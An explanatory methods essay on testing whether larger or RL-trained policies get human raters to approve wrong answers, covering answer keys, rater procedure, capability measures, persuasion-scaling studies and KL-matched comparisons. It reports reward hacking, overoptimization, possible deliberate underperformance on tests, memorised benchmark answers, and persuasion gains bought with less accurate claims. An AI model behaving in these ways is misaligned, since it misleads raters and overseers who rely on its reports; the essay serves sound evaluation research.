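*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a workable procedure for checking accepted answers. Language models from two families judged programs that had passed, without seeing the tests or the reference solution. When they judged a program incorrect, the researchers looked for a counterexample and turned any that confirmed the verdict into a new test. They kept a new test only if the reference solution and every program not labeled as wrongly accepted passed it. When two of the researchers checked 15 of these verdicts without knowing what the models had decided, one agreed with 10 and the other with 12, so people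 still need to check the result.

When an answer is rejected, the main danger is assuming that the answer key is right. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the verifier for a set of software tasks, 24 of which rejected good work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. OpenAI's engineers guarded against a related bias on SWE-bench Pro by forming their own view of each task before reading the automatic filter's analysis.

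Any correction to the answer key must apply to every policy's answers. If experts correct the key only where the large policy unexpectedly fails, they grade that policy more leniently than the small one.

### Items that a policy has already seen

Published problems often end up in training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models on each SWE-bench Verified problem, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

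Memorized answers raise correctness without any gain in skill, and a larger model probably memorizes more of them. Memorization can also change f, because the policy's remaining errors come from the other items, and raters may be better or worse at spotting errors on those.

The best protection is to write new items, keep them private and leave them out of the RL prompts. This also stops raters from looking up the answers. If new items cost too much, researchers can use problems published after every policy's training cutoff, or repeat the analysis without any item that a policy can recite.

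### Running the ratings

School testing has long dealt with similar problems. In 2022, 128 people scored about two million written mathematics answers for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing program. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) reports that the program's scorers see one answer at a time and can't look up the student's other answers. Raters in a study of persuasion similarly shouldn't know which policy wrote an answer. Researchers should remove model names and self-introductions but keep the layout and tone, which are part of what the study measures.

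In a study of persuasion, each rater should see each question only once, because a rater who sees two different answers to the same question learns that at least one is probably wrong, and may work out which. This differs from school testing, where scorers for the national assessment judge many answers to one question before moving on to the next, which keeps their standards consistent. With two policies, half the raters can judge the small policy's answers to the odd-numbered questions and the large policy's answers to the even-numbered ones, while the other half do the reverse. Every answer then gets a rating, and no rater sees a question twice.

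Each session should mix the policies' answers in random order. If a whole batch came from a policy that is right 95% of the time, raters might well stop looking for errors, and f would rise because of the batching rather than how the policy writes.

Time, pay and instructions should also stay the same. A flat fee per answer encourages raters to work fast, while a bonus for accurate verdicts encourages them to check. A fixed time limit is tighter for long answers than for short ones. If the large policy writes longer answers, some of the rise in f may come from length alone, so a study should report answer lengths for each policy.

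Testing programs also check their scorers. For some questions, scorers must first pass a qualifying test, and supervisors later review about 5% of each person's work. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes programs that mix in answers experts have already scored, then retrain or dismiss people who score too many of them wrongly. A study of persuasion can use such answers to catch careless raters, but it needs to set its exclusion rule in advance, because removing raters for approving wrong answers lowers f by construction.

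### Checking whether the raters have changed

If raters judge all the policies in the same few weeks, in random order, a gradual change in the raters affects every policy about equally. But a lab may want to compare a new policy with one that raters judged last year. Since then, the lab may have hired different raters, or the same raters may have grown used to AI writing and become more trusting or more suspicious.

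To measure this, the current raters re-judge a sample of the old answers. Suppose last year's raters approved 40% of the small policy's wrong answers, and this year's raters approve 50% of the large policy's. If this year's raters also approve 46% of the small policy's wrong answers, the change in raters accounts for about six of the ten points. The sample also needs to include right answers, because t can drift separately from f.

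The national assessment does this with answers from earlier years, and NCES expects the old and new scores to agree about as closely as two scorers did in the earlier year. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, warn that common ways of comparing old and new scores assume the wrong sampling model.

Researchers should re-rate either all of the old answers or a random sample of them. If they re-rate only answers that the earlier raters approved, and a tenth of those verdicts would flip by chance on a second reading, approval will fall from 100% to 90% without any drift.

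Drift can be small in a well-run program. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the testing company Measurement Incorporated's summary of its own research, reports stable scoring in mathematics, slightly stricter scoring of short English answers, and mixed changes for essays. The total effect on students' scores was less than one point on scales several hundred points long. Casual online raters, who get much less training, may drift more.

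### Keeping AI assistance fixed

Raters may work with an AI assistant that looks for errors or runs code. The assistant is then part of the rating procedure, so its model version, instructions and tools should stay the same throughout the study. If a lab upgrades the assistant after rating one policy and before rating the next, the upgrade may lower f, which could hide a rise in persuasiveness.

A fixed assistant can still favor one policy. If it comes from the same model family as the policy, it may share the policy's blind spots, and asking it again won't help much. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives a limit on what repeated checks can achieve. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and the assistant always accepts right answers but can never recognize 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the 50 right ones and 5 wrong ones will pass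 however many times the assistant checks, so at least about 9% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Han also cites a study of 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Before the ratings start, researchers should run the assistant alone on answers from each policy and calculate its true- and false-approval rates against the key. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of criteria a given model's outputs fail that a judge wrongly marks as passed. The test has to use the policies' own errors, because an assistant that catches planted mistakes may still miss the ones a policy tends to make. (Errors from stronger models may be harder for any verifier to catch.)

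If the assistant misses more of the large policy's errors, a better choice is an assistant from another model family or one that checks sources and runs code. Some raters should also work without an assistant. If f rises with model size only among raters who use one, the assistant is probably missing the large policy's errors and the raters are trusting its verdict.

### What checkable tasks leave out

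Persuasion is most worrying where nobody can check the answer, as with a long-range forecast or a plan for a new kind of experiment. Researchers can't use such tasks in a study that needs an answer key, so they have to imitate them by giving raters less time, information or training than the people who made the key. Wen and colleagues limited raters' time.

But a hurried expert and an unhurried novice may make different mistakes. The expert skims and relies on layout and length, while the novice may read every line and still accept a technical argument they can't assess, and more time wouldn't help much. The results of a study that only limits time may therefore be weak evidence about people who lack the expertise to judge an answer.

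Training may also differ by task. Developers can train a policy on code and mathematics against a verifier, but for advice or forecasts, the reward may depend almost entirely on what raters like. The policy could then become much more persuasive than its predecessor about advice but no more persuasive about code, and a study that used only code would miss the increase.

Even on checkable tasks, the answer key may cover only part of what matters. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* concludes that one of its tasks tests whether an agent can deliver a program that works with a specified interface, not whether the agent can solve partial differential equations.

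Researchers can get some indication of how raters would do on tasks that nobody can check by varying the raters' time and expertise. For example, they could give some novices and experts three minutes, others ten and others an hour. If the large policy's f exceeds the small policy's by a margin that grows as raters have less time or expertise, the margin may be larger still on uncheckable tasks. If having an hour makes no difference to the novices, longer deadlines are unlikely to protect them.

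## Measuring capability without the raters

With a sound answer key, researchers can tell how often a policy was right on the items that raters judged, but not whether it could have done better. Suppose a policy answers 200 of 400 questions correctly when it writes for raters, but 260 when researchers ask only for the final answer. On at least 60 questions, it gave raters a wrong answer but produced the right one when asked for the answer alone. A second policy gets 200 right either way. Both are right 50% of the time when writing for raters, but the second probably can't answer the remaining questions correctly, while training may have made the first more likely to give answers that raters like.

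A separate measure of capability also lets researchers compare equally capable policies. A policy that knows more has more material for a convincing argument, whether or not its conclusion is right. If the large policy has a higher false-approval rate f, researchers can check whether other policies of the same capability do too. Correctness on the rated answers is a poor measure of capability for this comparison, because anything that changes how a policy writes for raters can also change how often those answers are correct.

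### Three ways to measure it

One way to measure capability without the raters is to run every policy on a separate benchmark of the same kind of task, graded by hidden tests. No rater has to read the answers, so the benchmark can be large. For a policy that is right half the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is five percentage points with 100 questions and one percentage point with 2,500.

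Researchers can also ask the policy the rated questions again, request only the answer, and grade it against an answer key. A persuasive explanation then cannot affect the score, and the result is directly comparable with the rated answers. On mathematics and similar tasks, forbidding all working would understate capability, so the policy should be free to work through the problem, with only its final answer graded.

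Finally, researchers can collect several attempts at each question, which separates a lucky answer from a reliable one. The average over attempts estimates how often the policy is right. The share of questions with at least one right attempt shows what is within its reach, but guessing inflates that figure. On questions with four options, a policy that guesses at random will hit the right answer at least once in five attempts 76% of the time. (The same counting, applied to the starting model, shows what it could do before RL.)

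Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of skills. *Safetywashing* (2024) combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, based on the dimension along which models vary most, and checks how closely safety benchmarks correlate with that score. This method needs many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) had 18 models and five measures, and its analysis found that this was too little data to support any common dimension. A study that rates four or ten policies should probably use one benchmark close to the rated task, chosen before seeing the ratings.

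### The imitation models that raters liked

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports an early case of raters and benchmarks disagreeing. The researchers fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of data. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

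On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the same kind of training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, the original LLaMA model also wrote one 13% of the time, and the imitation model with the most training data did so 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the original model's answers and 98% of the imitation model's. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in confident, well-structured answers.

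That is plausible, but the design doesn't establish it. The raters and the benchmark used different questions, and the researchers had removed coding prompts from the rating because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably. Nobody measured how often raters approved wrong answers. The raters may also have been partly right, since the original models often ignored instructions while the imitation models stayed on task.

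The fall in the benchmark score is ambiguous too. The researchers attribute it to a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks. Natural Questions counted only exact matches, so a model that had learned to reply in full sentences could have lost marks on correct answers. Measuring capability and collecting ratings on the same questions, with a grading rule that accepted correct answers in full sentences, would have resolved much of the ambiguity.

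### When the score changes and the capability doesn't

RL can raise a benchmark score just by changing where a model writes its answer. Many benchmarks rely on an answer extractor, a program that finds the answer in the model's text and compares it with the key. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a model that ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RL on mathematics, its successor put B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. Both answers were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes counted the first as wrong.

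Lyu took four pairs of published models of about 7 billion parameters, each from before and after RL, and scored the same outputs in two ways. On three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with answer extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points with an extractor that accepted a stated answer in either format. A change of format therefore accounted for 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors. The estimate was 77% when independent language models read the responses.

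Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' makers hadn't used them for, so these were not the developers' own published evaluations. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained in another way, almost none of the gain was due to format. But the check takes little compute because it only involves rescoring stored outputs. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) ran it with a strict and a relaxed extractor. For one small model on a commonsense test, training cut the share of responses that were right but in the wrong format from 38.8% to 0.6%, which by itself would raise the strict score by about 38 points.

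A model can score below its ability for other reasons. Lyu couldn't read the answers of one 1.5-billion-parameter starting model because nearly all its outputs ran to the length limit. A low score for that model would reflect its failure to stop more than its knowledge. Refusals have a similar effect, and a policy that can recognize a test might deliberately underperform.

One remedy is to try several prompts with worked examples and keep the setting that works best for each policy on questions outside the final test. Another is light fine-tuning on the task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same two starting models on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions, the scores rose to 22 and 27. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 10, 17 or 22 depending on its fine-tuning. The researchers think fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it already knows, but ChatGPT wrote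 the examples, so some of the gain may come from new knowledge.

A benchmark can also be too easy. If two policies both score 98%, they may still differ widely on harder problems, and a study would wrongly treat them as equally capable. The benchmark should leave the best policy room to score higher and still let the weakest one score clearly above chance.

### Comparing policies with the same score

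The simplest way to use a capability score is to compare policies with the same score. Researchers might compare a fully trained small policy with an early version of the large one that scores the same, then check whether raters approve the large policy's wrong answers more often. This tests whether size matters when capability is equal. The comparison requires no assumption about how capability affects f, but it only covers the range of scores that both sizes reach.

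Choosing a small policy to match a large one by its score introduces a bias, because a policy with an unusually high score was probably also lucky. Suppose the small candidates have true abilities averaging 50%, with a standard deviation of five points, and the large policy's true ability is 60%. If researchers pick a small candidate that scored 60% on 100 questions, its true ability is on average only about 55%. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 59%. Researchers should check the match on questions they didn't use to choose the candidate.

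A harder problem is that matching can hide some of the effect of size. A small policy can equal a large one only if something else made up for its size, such as better data or more fine-tuning, and that may also have made its answers more convincing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that other researchers fine-tuned to attract engagement. Its posts spread further through a social network than those of a 70-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT-4o. Matched policies should therefore have the same kind of training where possible.

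### Adjusting for capability

With more policies, researchers can enter capability into a regression as a covariate, a variable whose influence the regression estimates and removes from the comparison. These numbers are invented:

| Policy | Capability | False-approval rate f |
|---|---|---|
| Small, before RL | 40% | 30% |
| Small, after RL | 44% | 38% |
| Large, before RL | 60% | 36% |
| Large, after RL | 64% | 44% |

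Without adjustment, the larger size raises f by six points and RL raises it by eight. Suppose that, across many other models, f rises by 0.3 points per point of capability, perhaps because a more capable policy can surround a wrong conclusion with more correct facts. The 20-point difference in capability between the sizes then accounts for all six points. RL added only four points of capability, which accounts for 1.2 of its eight points and leaves 6.8 unexplained.

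The effect of model size is six points before adjusting for capability and zero after. The unadjusted figure shows what will happen if a lab replaces the small policy with the large one and keeps the same raters, who will miss more of the large policy's errors. The adjusted figure measures whether size makes errors more acceptable beyond what the gain in capability would predict. Because adjustment removes any persuasion that capability itself makes possible, a lab that looked only at the adjusted figure could wrongly conclude that its raters were coping.

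For RL, the 6.8 points are the more interesting figure because they suggest that the policy learned something that raises approval but not capability. They don't yet measure persuasiveness, since the mix of errors may also have changed.

The four policies in the table aren't enough to estimate the slope of 0.3. In every comparison, size adds 20 points of capability and RL adds four, so any other slope would fit the table equally well and give a different split. Estimating the slope requires more policies, preferably from several model families, in which capability varies separately from size and training.

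The capability scores must also be accurate. Suppose the RL policies had learned a new answer format and a poorly designed extractor had inflated the gain from four points to 22.5, as in Lyu's results. The adjustment would then subtract 6.75 points, leaving an apparent rise in f of only 1.25 points beyond the effect of capability, and most of the evidence of a problem would disappear.

### Persuasion experiments across model sizes

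The best worked-out designs come from experiments on political persuasion, which measure how much members of the public change their attitude to a policy proposal after a model argues for it. Participants don't approve or reject answers, and many of the proposals have no right answer, so the results don't estimate f. But these experiments cover a far wider range of model sizes than any of the rater experiments described so far, and they show what adjustment does in practice. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) warns that persuasion scores may partly reflect general capability, so two persuasion measures may agree only because both track capability.

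In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues. They fine-tuned the 22 open models, which ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, in the same way. Each of 25,982 participants read one message, or none, and then reported an opinion. A message from a model of average size shifted attitudes by 5.8 percentage points. The estimates imply that this shift grows by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

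The researchers then scored each message on whether it was legible, on topic and on the assigned side. Larger models met these criteria more reliably. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

Larger models are still more persuasive, partly because they stay on topic more often, and a message that wanders off topic is unlikely to persuade anyone. The adjusted result means that larger models had no clear advantage over smaller ones that completed the task equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that even this explanation is tentative. They hadn't registered the analysis in advance, and because they couldn't assign size or task completion at random, some other property of the models might explain both the scores and the persuasion.

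GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus also already had full marks on this score, which the researchers took as a sign that single messages would soon stop becoming more persuasive as models grew. But the score only checks whether a message is coherent and on topic. It doesn't measure other skills, such as choosing better evidence, so full marks are only weak evidence that those skills wouldn't make messages more persuasive.

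A larger experiment used conversations instead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 models. The researchers measured scale by pretraining compute and gave many of the open models the same conversational training, so that differences among these models would reflect scale and not later training.

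| Models compared | Extra attitude change per tenfold computation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with the same conversational training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models trained further by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The 1.83 figure is the best estimate of the effect of scale when later training stays the same. The developers' own models showed no reliable trend, because each company had trained its models differently.

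Later training made a large difference to persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points. If the trend across all models continued, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict attitude change and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

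Among the open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate in their claims. Later training had the opposite relationship with accuracy. The share of claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the other. Using the reward model to pick the open models' replies raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

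This gives people studying raters a reason to expect different problems from size and from RL, although the false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a 405-billion-parameter model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, and accuracy may have fallen as a by-product of making more of them.

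In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) varied how a model could present its case, though not the model's size. Their AI systems shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and wrote 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. In a second study, some participants were randomly assigned to an AI limited to about the debaters' message length and speed. Its effect dropped by 4.2 points, making it as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching since the first study.

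The limit changed how much and how fast the models could write, but not their underlying capability. The 4.2-point change at equal capability shows that even an accurate capability score can't replace a direct test of persuasion. The experiment also avoids the main weakness of the 2024 analysis because it randomly assigned participants to the limited AI. Checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, but length and speed also fell, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

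Researchers could do something similar with raters by capping the length of every policy's answers for a random half of the items. If the large policy's f exceeds the small policy's only when answers are uncapped, longer answers probably explain the difference. The cap may also remove working that helps raters recognize right answers, so researchers would also need to track the true-approval rate.

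## Comparing policies at equal KL distance

Suppose a lab trains a small and a large policy for 1,000 RL steps each, against the same reward model. Afterwards, raters approve 46% of the small policy's wrong answers and 41% of the large policy's. But the 1,000 steps may have changed the small policy much more than the large one. If the lab compared the two after equal amounts of change, usually measured by KL distance, it might find the large policy more misleading.

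### Estimating KL distance from samples

For a prompt x, a trained policy π and its starting model π₀, the KL distance is:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The sum runs over every possible output y, and a study averages the result over its prompts. The order of the two models matters, and studies of RL put the trained policy first. In the earlier yes-or-no example, where training raised the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 90%, this order gives a distance of 0.37 nats, while the reverse order gives 0.51.

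A language model has far too many possible outputs to add up, so researchers estimate the distance in three steps:

1. Sample outputs from the trained policy.
2. Calculate the log-probability of each output under both models.
3. Subtract the starting model's figure from the trained policy's, and average the differences.

An output with a log-probability of −40 under the trained policy and −46 under the starting model contributes a difference of 6 nats to the KL estimate. Calculating this difference requires probabilities from both models, so outsiders usually can't do it for a commercial model.

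Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative even though the true distance never is. In the yes-or-no example, each "yes" contributes 0.59 and each "no" contributes −1.61. A sample of ten answers with three "no"s averages −0.07, and about 7% of ten-answer samples contain three or more.

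Many software libraries use John Schulman's correction, which adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each output's contribution. The added term averages to zero and keeps every contribution from being negative. But it doesn't reliably reduce the noise, and Amini and colleagues found that it can make it much worse.

Their own method calculates the exact KL distance between the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position in an output, then adds up the results. The estimate is never noisier than the basic one and takes no extra computation. For a one-word answer, it gives 0.37 with no sampling error.

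Researchers should estimate KL distance on the questions raters will see, with the same sampling settings, because training may have changed a policy much more on its training prompts than on the study's questions.

### The best-of-n formula is an upper bound

For best-of-n sampling, researchers usually calculate the KL distance instead of estimating it. Let u be the share of the starting model's outputs that score below a given output on the proxy reward. Under ordinary sampling, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log-ratio of the two densities is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

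| Outputs drawn (n) | KL distance by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL distance. Its derivation assumes that the same output almost never appears twice among the n draws. Drawing the same number of outputs from a small and a large policy therefore may not move both equally far, even though the formula doesn't depend on the policy or the reward model.

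Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a reward that prefers 1. No matter how many answers (n) one draws, the result can't be more extreme than always answering 1, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the starting model. At n = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats when the true distance is 0.46, and at n = 64 it gives 3.17 when the true distance is 0.69.

If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 64 draws, the error stays below 0.1 nats if no output has a probability above about 1 in 80,000. Paragraph-length answers will usually meet this condition, but one-word answers won't. On short answers, the error can also differ by model size. A policy that already gives the top-scoring answer 90% of the time can move at most 0.11 nats, while one that gives it half the time can move up to 0.69.

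Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate, which uses the starting model's probability ε for the output that was finally chosen. With q = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that this output appears at least once in n draws, the estimate is:

q·log(q/ε) + (1 − q)·[log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n]

Researchers average it over the chosen outputs. In the example with four draws, the average is 0.50, much closer to the true 0.46. Beirami and colleagues believe the average is never below the true value, but they haven't proved it.

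### Comparing two curves

The lab from the opening example could save checkpoints of both policies throughout training and have raters judge them at the same KL distances. In these invented results, raters approve 80% of right answers at every distance.

| KL distance (nats) | Small: approval | Small: correctness | Small: f | Large: approval | Large: correctness | Large: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
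| 0 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 62% | 60% | 34% |
| 4 | 55% | 44% | 35% | 66% | 63% | 41% |
| 9 | 58% | 45% | 40% | 68% | 64% | 47% |
| 16 | 61% | 44% | 46% | 70% | 63% | 53% |

After 1,000 steps, the small policy had moved 16 nats and the large one 4, which explains the original 46% and 41%. At every distance in the table, raters approve more of the large policy's wrong answers. Part of that difference existed before RL, but f also rose slightly more for the large policy between 0 and 16 nats, by 19 points compared with 16. For both sizes, approval kept rising after correctness peaked at 9 nats, which is overoptimization with approval as the proxy.

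Saved copies are rarely at exactly the chosen distances, so the lab should save them often and use the nearest, or interpolate between neighbors. It should choose the distances before anyone sees the ratings. Even spacing in the square root of KL (0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats) works well because quality tends to change quickly at first and then more slowly. The comparison should stop at the largest distance that both sizes reach. Training runs of the same model can differ, so each size needs more than one run.

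### The overoptimization curves of 2022

The experiment by Gao and colleagues remains the template for this design. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project in place of raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the comparisons and held back the rest for checking. The starting models were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and most of the RL ran without a KL penalty.

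With d = √KL, and the starting model's average gold reward set to zero, these curves fitted the gold reward R:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both cases, α determines the early gain and β determines how strongly further optimization reduces it. For RL, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy reward model, but β fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold reward started to decline.

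The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β with a value of α²/4β. For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 draws. For RL with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak would be at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

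Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 outputs, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. The RL curve has weaker support. It can't hold near zero KL distance, where its slope would be infinite, and they chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Correctness may not follow the same curves. Four or five KL distances are too few to test a curve's shape properly, so with only that many, researchers should compare the measured values directly and treat any fitted peak as a rough estimate.

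### What happened when the policy was larger

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. They later repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and got similar results.

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both sizes, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. The gaps between proxy and gold reward were also nearly equal, which they take as a sign that both policies exploited the proxy to a similar extent. They suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, without putting more optimization pressure on the reward model.

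If the same held for human raters, a large and a small policy at equal KL distance would owe about the same amount of their approval to the raters' mistakes. But the experiment is weak evidence for this because it compared only two sizes, both small by current standards, and had no human to persuade. The gold reward stood in for human preferences, so an answer that fools people could score well on both the gold and proxy rewards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this kind of error.

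They also warn that the curves may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs weren't. Those more capable policies are the ones a study of persuasion has to cover.

### Equal KL is not equal optimization

Best-of-n sampling gains far more per nat of KL distance than RL. Its distance grows only with the logarithm of n, because it selects among outputs the starting model already produces. In RL, each step builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The gains and the later losses therefore come at much larger distances with RL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance shouldn't be used to compare different methods. A study that used best-of-n for the small policy and RL for the large one would probably make the small one look more heavily optimized at the same distance.

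Even within one method, some changes increase the KL distance without affecting quality. If training replaces "however" with "but" throughout a policy's answers, the distance rises and the answers are no more convincing. Conversely, a small change, such as dropping a sentence that admits doubt, could change many raters' verdicts.

KL distance adds up over tokens, so it depends on answer length. If training adds an average of 0.02 nats per token, the total is 4 nats for a 200-token answer and 8 for a 400-token answer. If the large policy writes longer answers, it has changed less per token at equal total distance. Researchers should report the distance per token and the average length along with the total. They shouldn't match on distance per token alone, because a policy could then lengthen its answers with little effect on the measured distance.

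A model's starting probabilities also affect how much its behavior can change within a given KL distance. Suppose a certain kind of misleading argument appears in 20% of a large starting model's answers and 1% of a small one's. Making it appear in every answer takes at least 1.6 nats for the large model, while the same 1.6 nats would raise the small model's rate to only about 50%. The large model would then mislead twice as often at the same KL distance, because of what each model was already likely to write and not because the reward affected the large one more strongly.

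### Matching on steps, proxy score or distance

A study can also match policies on training steps or on the proxy reward, and each choice answers a different question.

| Match on | What the comparison shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | What the same training schedule does to each size | A step may change one size more than the other |
| Proxy score | How good the outputs are when the reward model likes them equally | The larger policy often starts with a higher score |
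| KL distance | What each policy is like after an equal change from its starting model | Method, length and starting probabilities affect how much a nat achieves |

Comparing policies after the same number of training steps suits a lab that wants to know what its usual training schedule will produce, but it can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of how much the policy changed. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved a shorter KL distance than the smaller one after the same number of steps.

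Matching policies on proxy score has two advantages. RL and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance. The comparison is also easy to interpret, because if two policies get the same proxy score but one answers fewer questions correctly, more of that policy's score must come from something other than correctness. But a large policy may already score 1.0 before RL, while a small one needs thousands of steps to get there. The comparison would then be between a large policy with no RL training and a heavily trained small one.

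KL distance is the best main measure for comparing model sizes under one training method. Gao and colleagues found that RL runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. A study that saves its policies regularly can report results on all three measures with little extra work. If the large policy has the higher f on all three, the choice of measure doesn't explain the difference.

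### Later experiments on size

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that policy size did matter. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods. These methods train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model or RL. GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries against human-written ones.

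The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted this pattern well, but a best-of-n curve fitted about equally well. With the same training settings, the smallest policy moved much further from its starting model and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest deteriorated less. The smaller policies' preferences also depended more on length, so they may have learned a cruder shortcut. However, GPT-4 may favor some of the same superficial features as human raters, and the win rate doesn't measure correctness.

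More recent experiments have produced mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to answer medical questions while a weak verifier checked their answers against lists of criteria. All three reached similar proxy scores from the verifier, and the larger ones scored higher with a separate reference panel. However, the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less exploitation of the reward in larger models that work with images and text, although a 32-billion-parameter model still had an exploitation rate of 11.9% in the best case.

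Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give the clearest sign that a larger policy might exploit its judge sooner, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using preferences from a 4-billion-parameter judge. They used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard.

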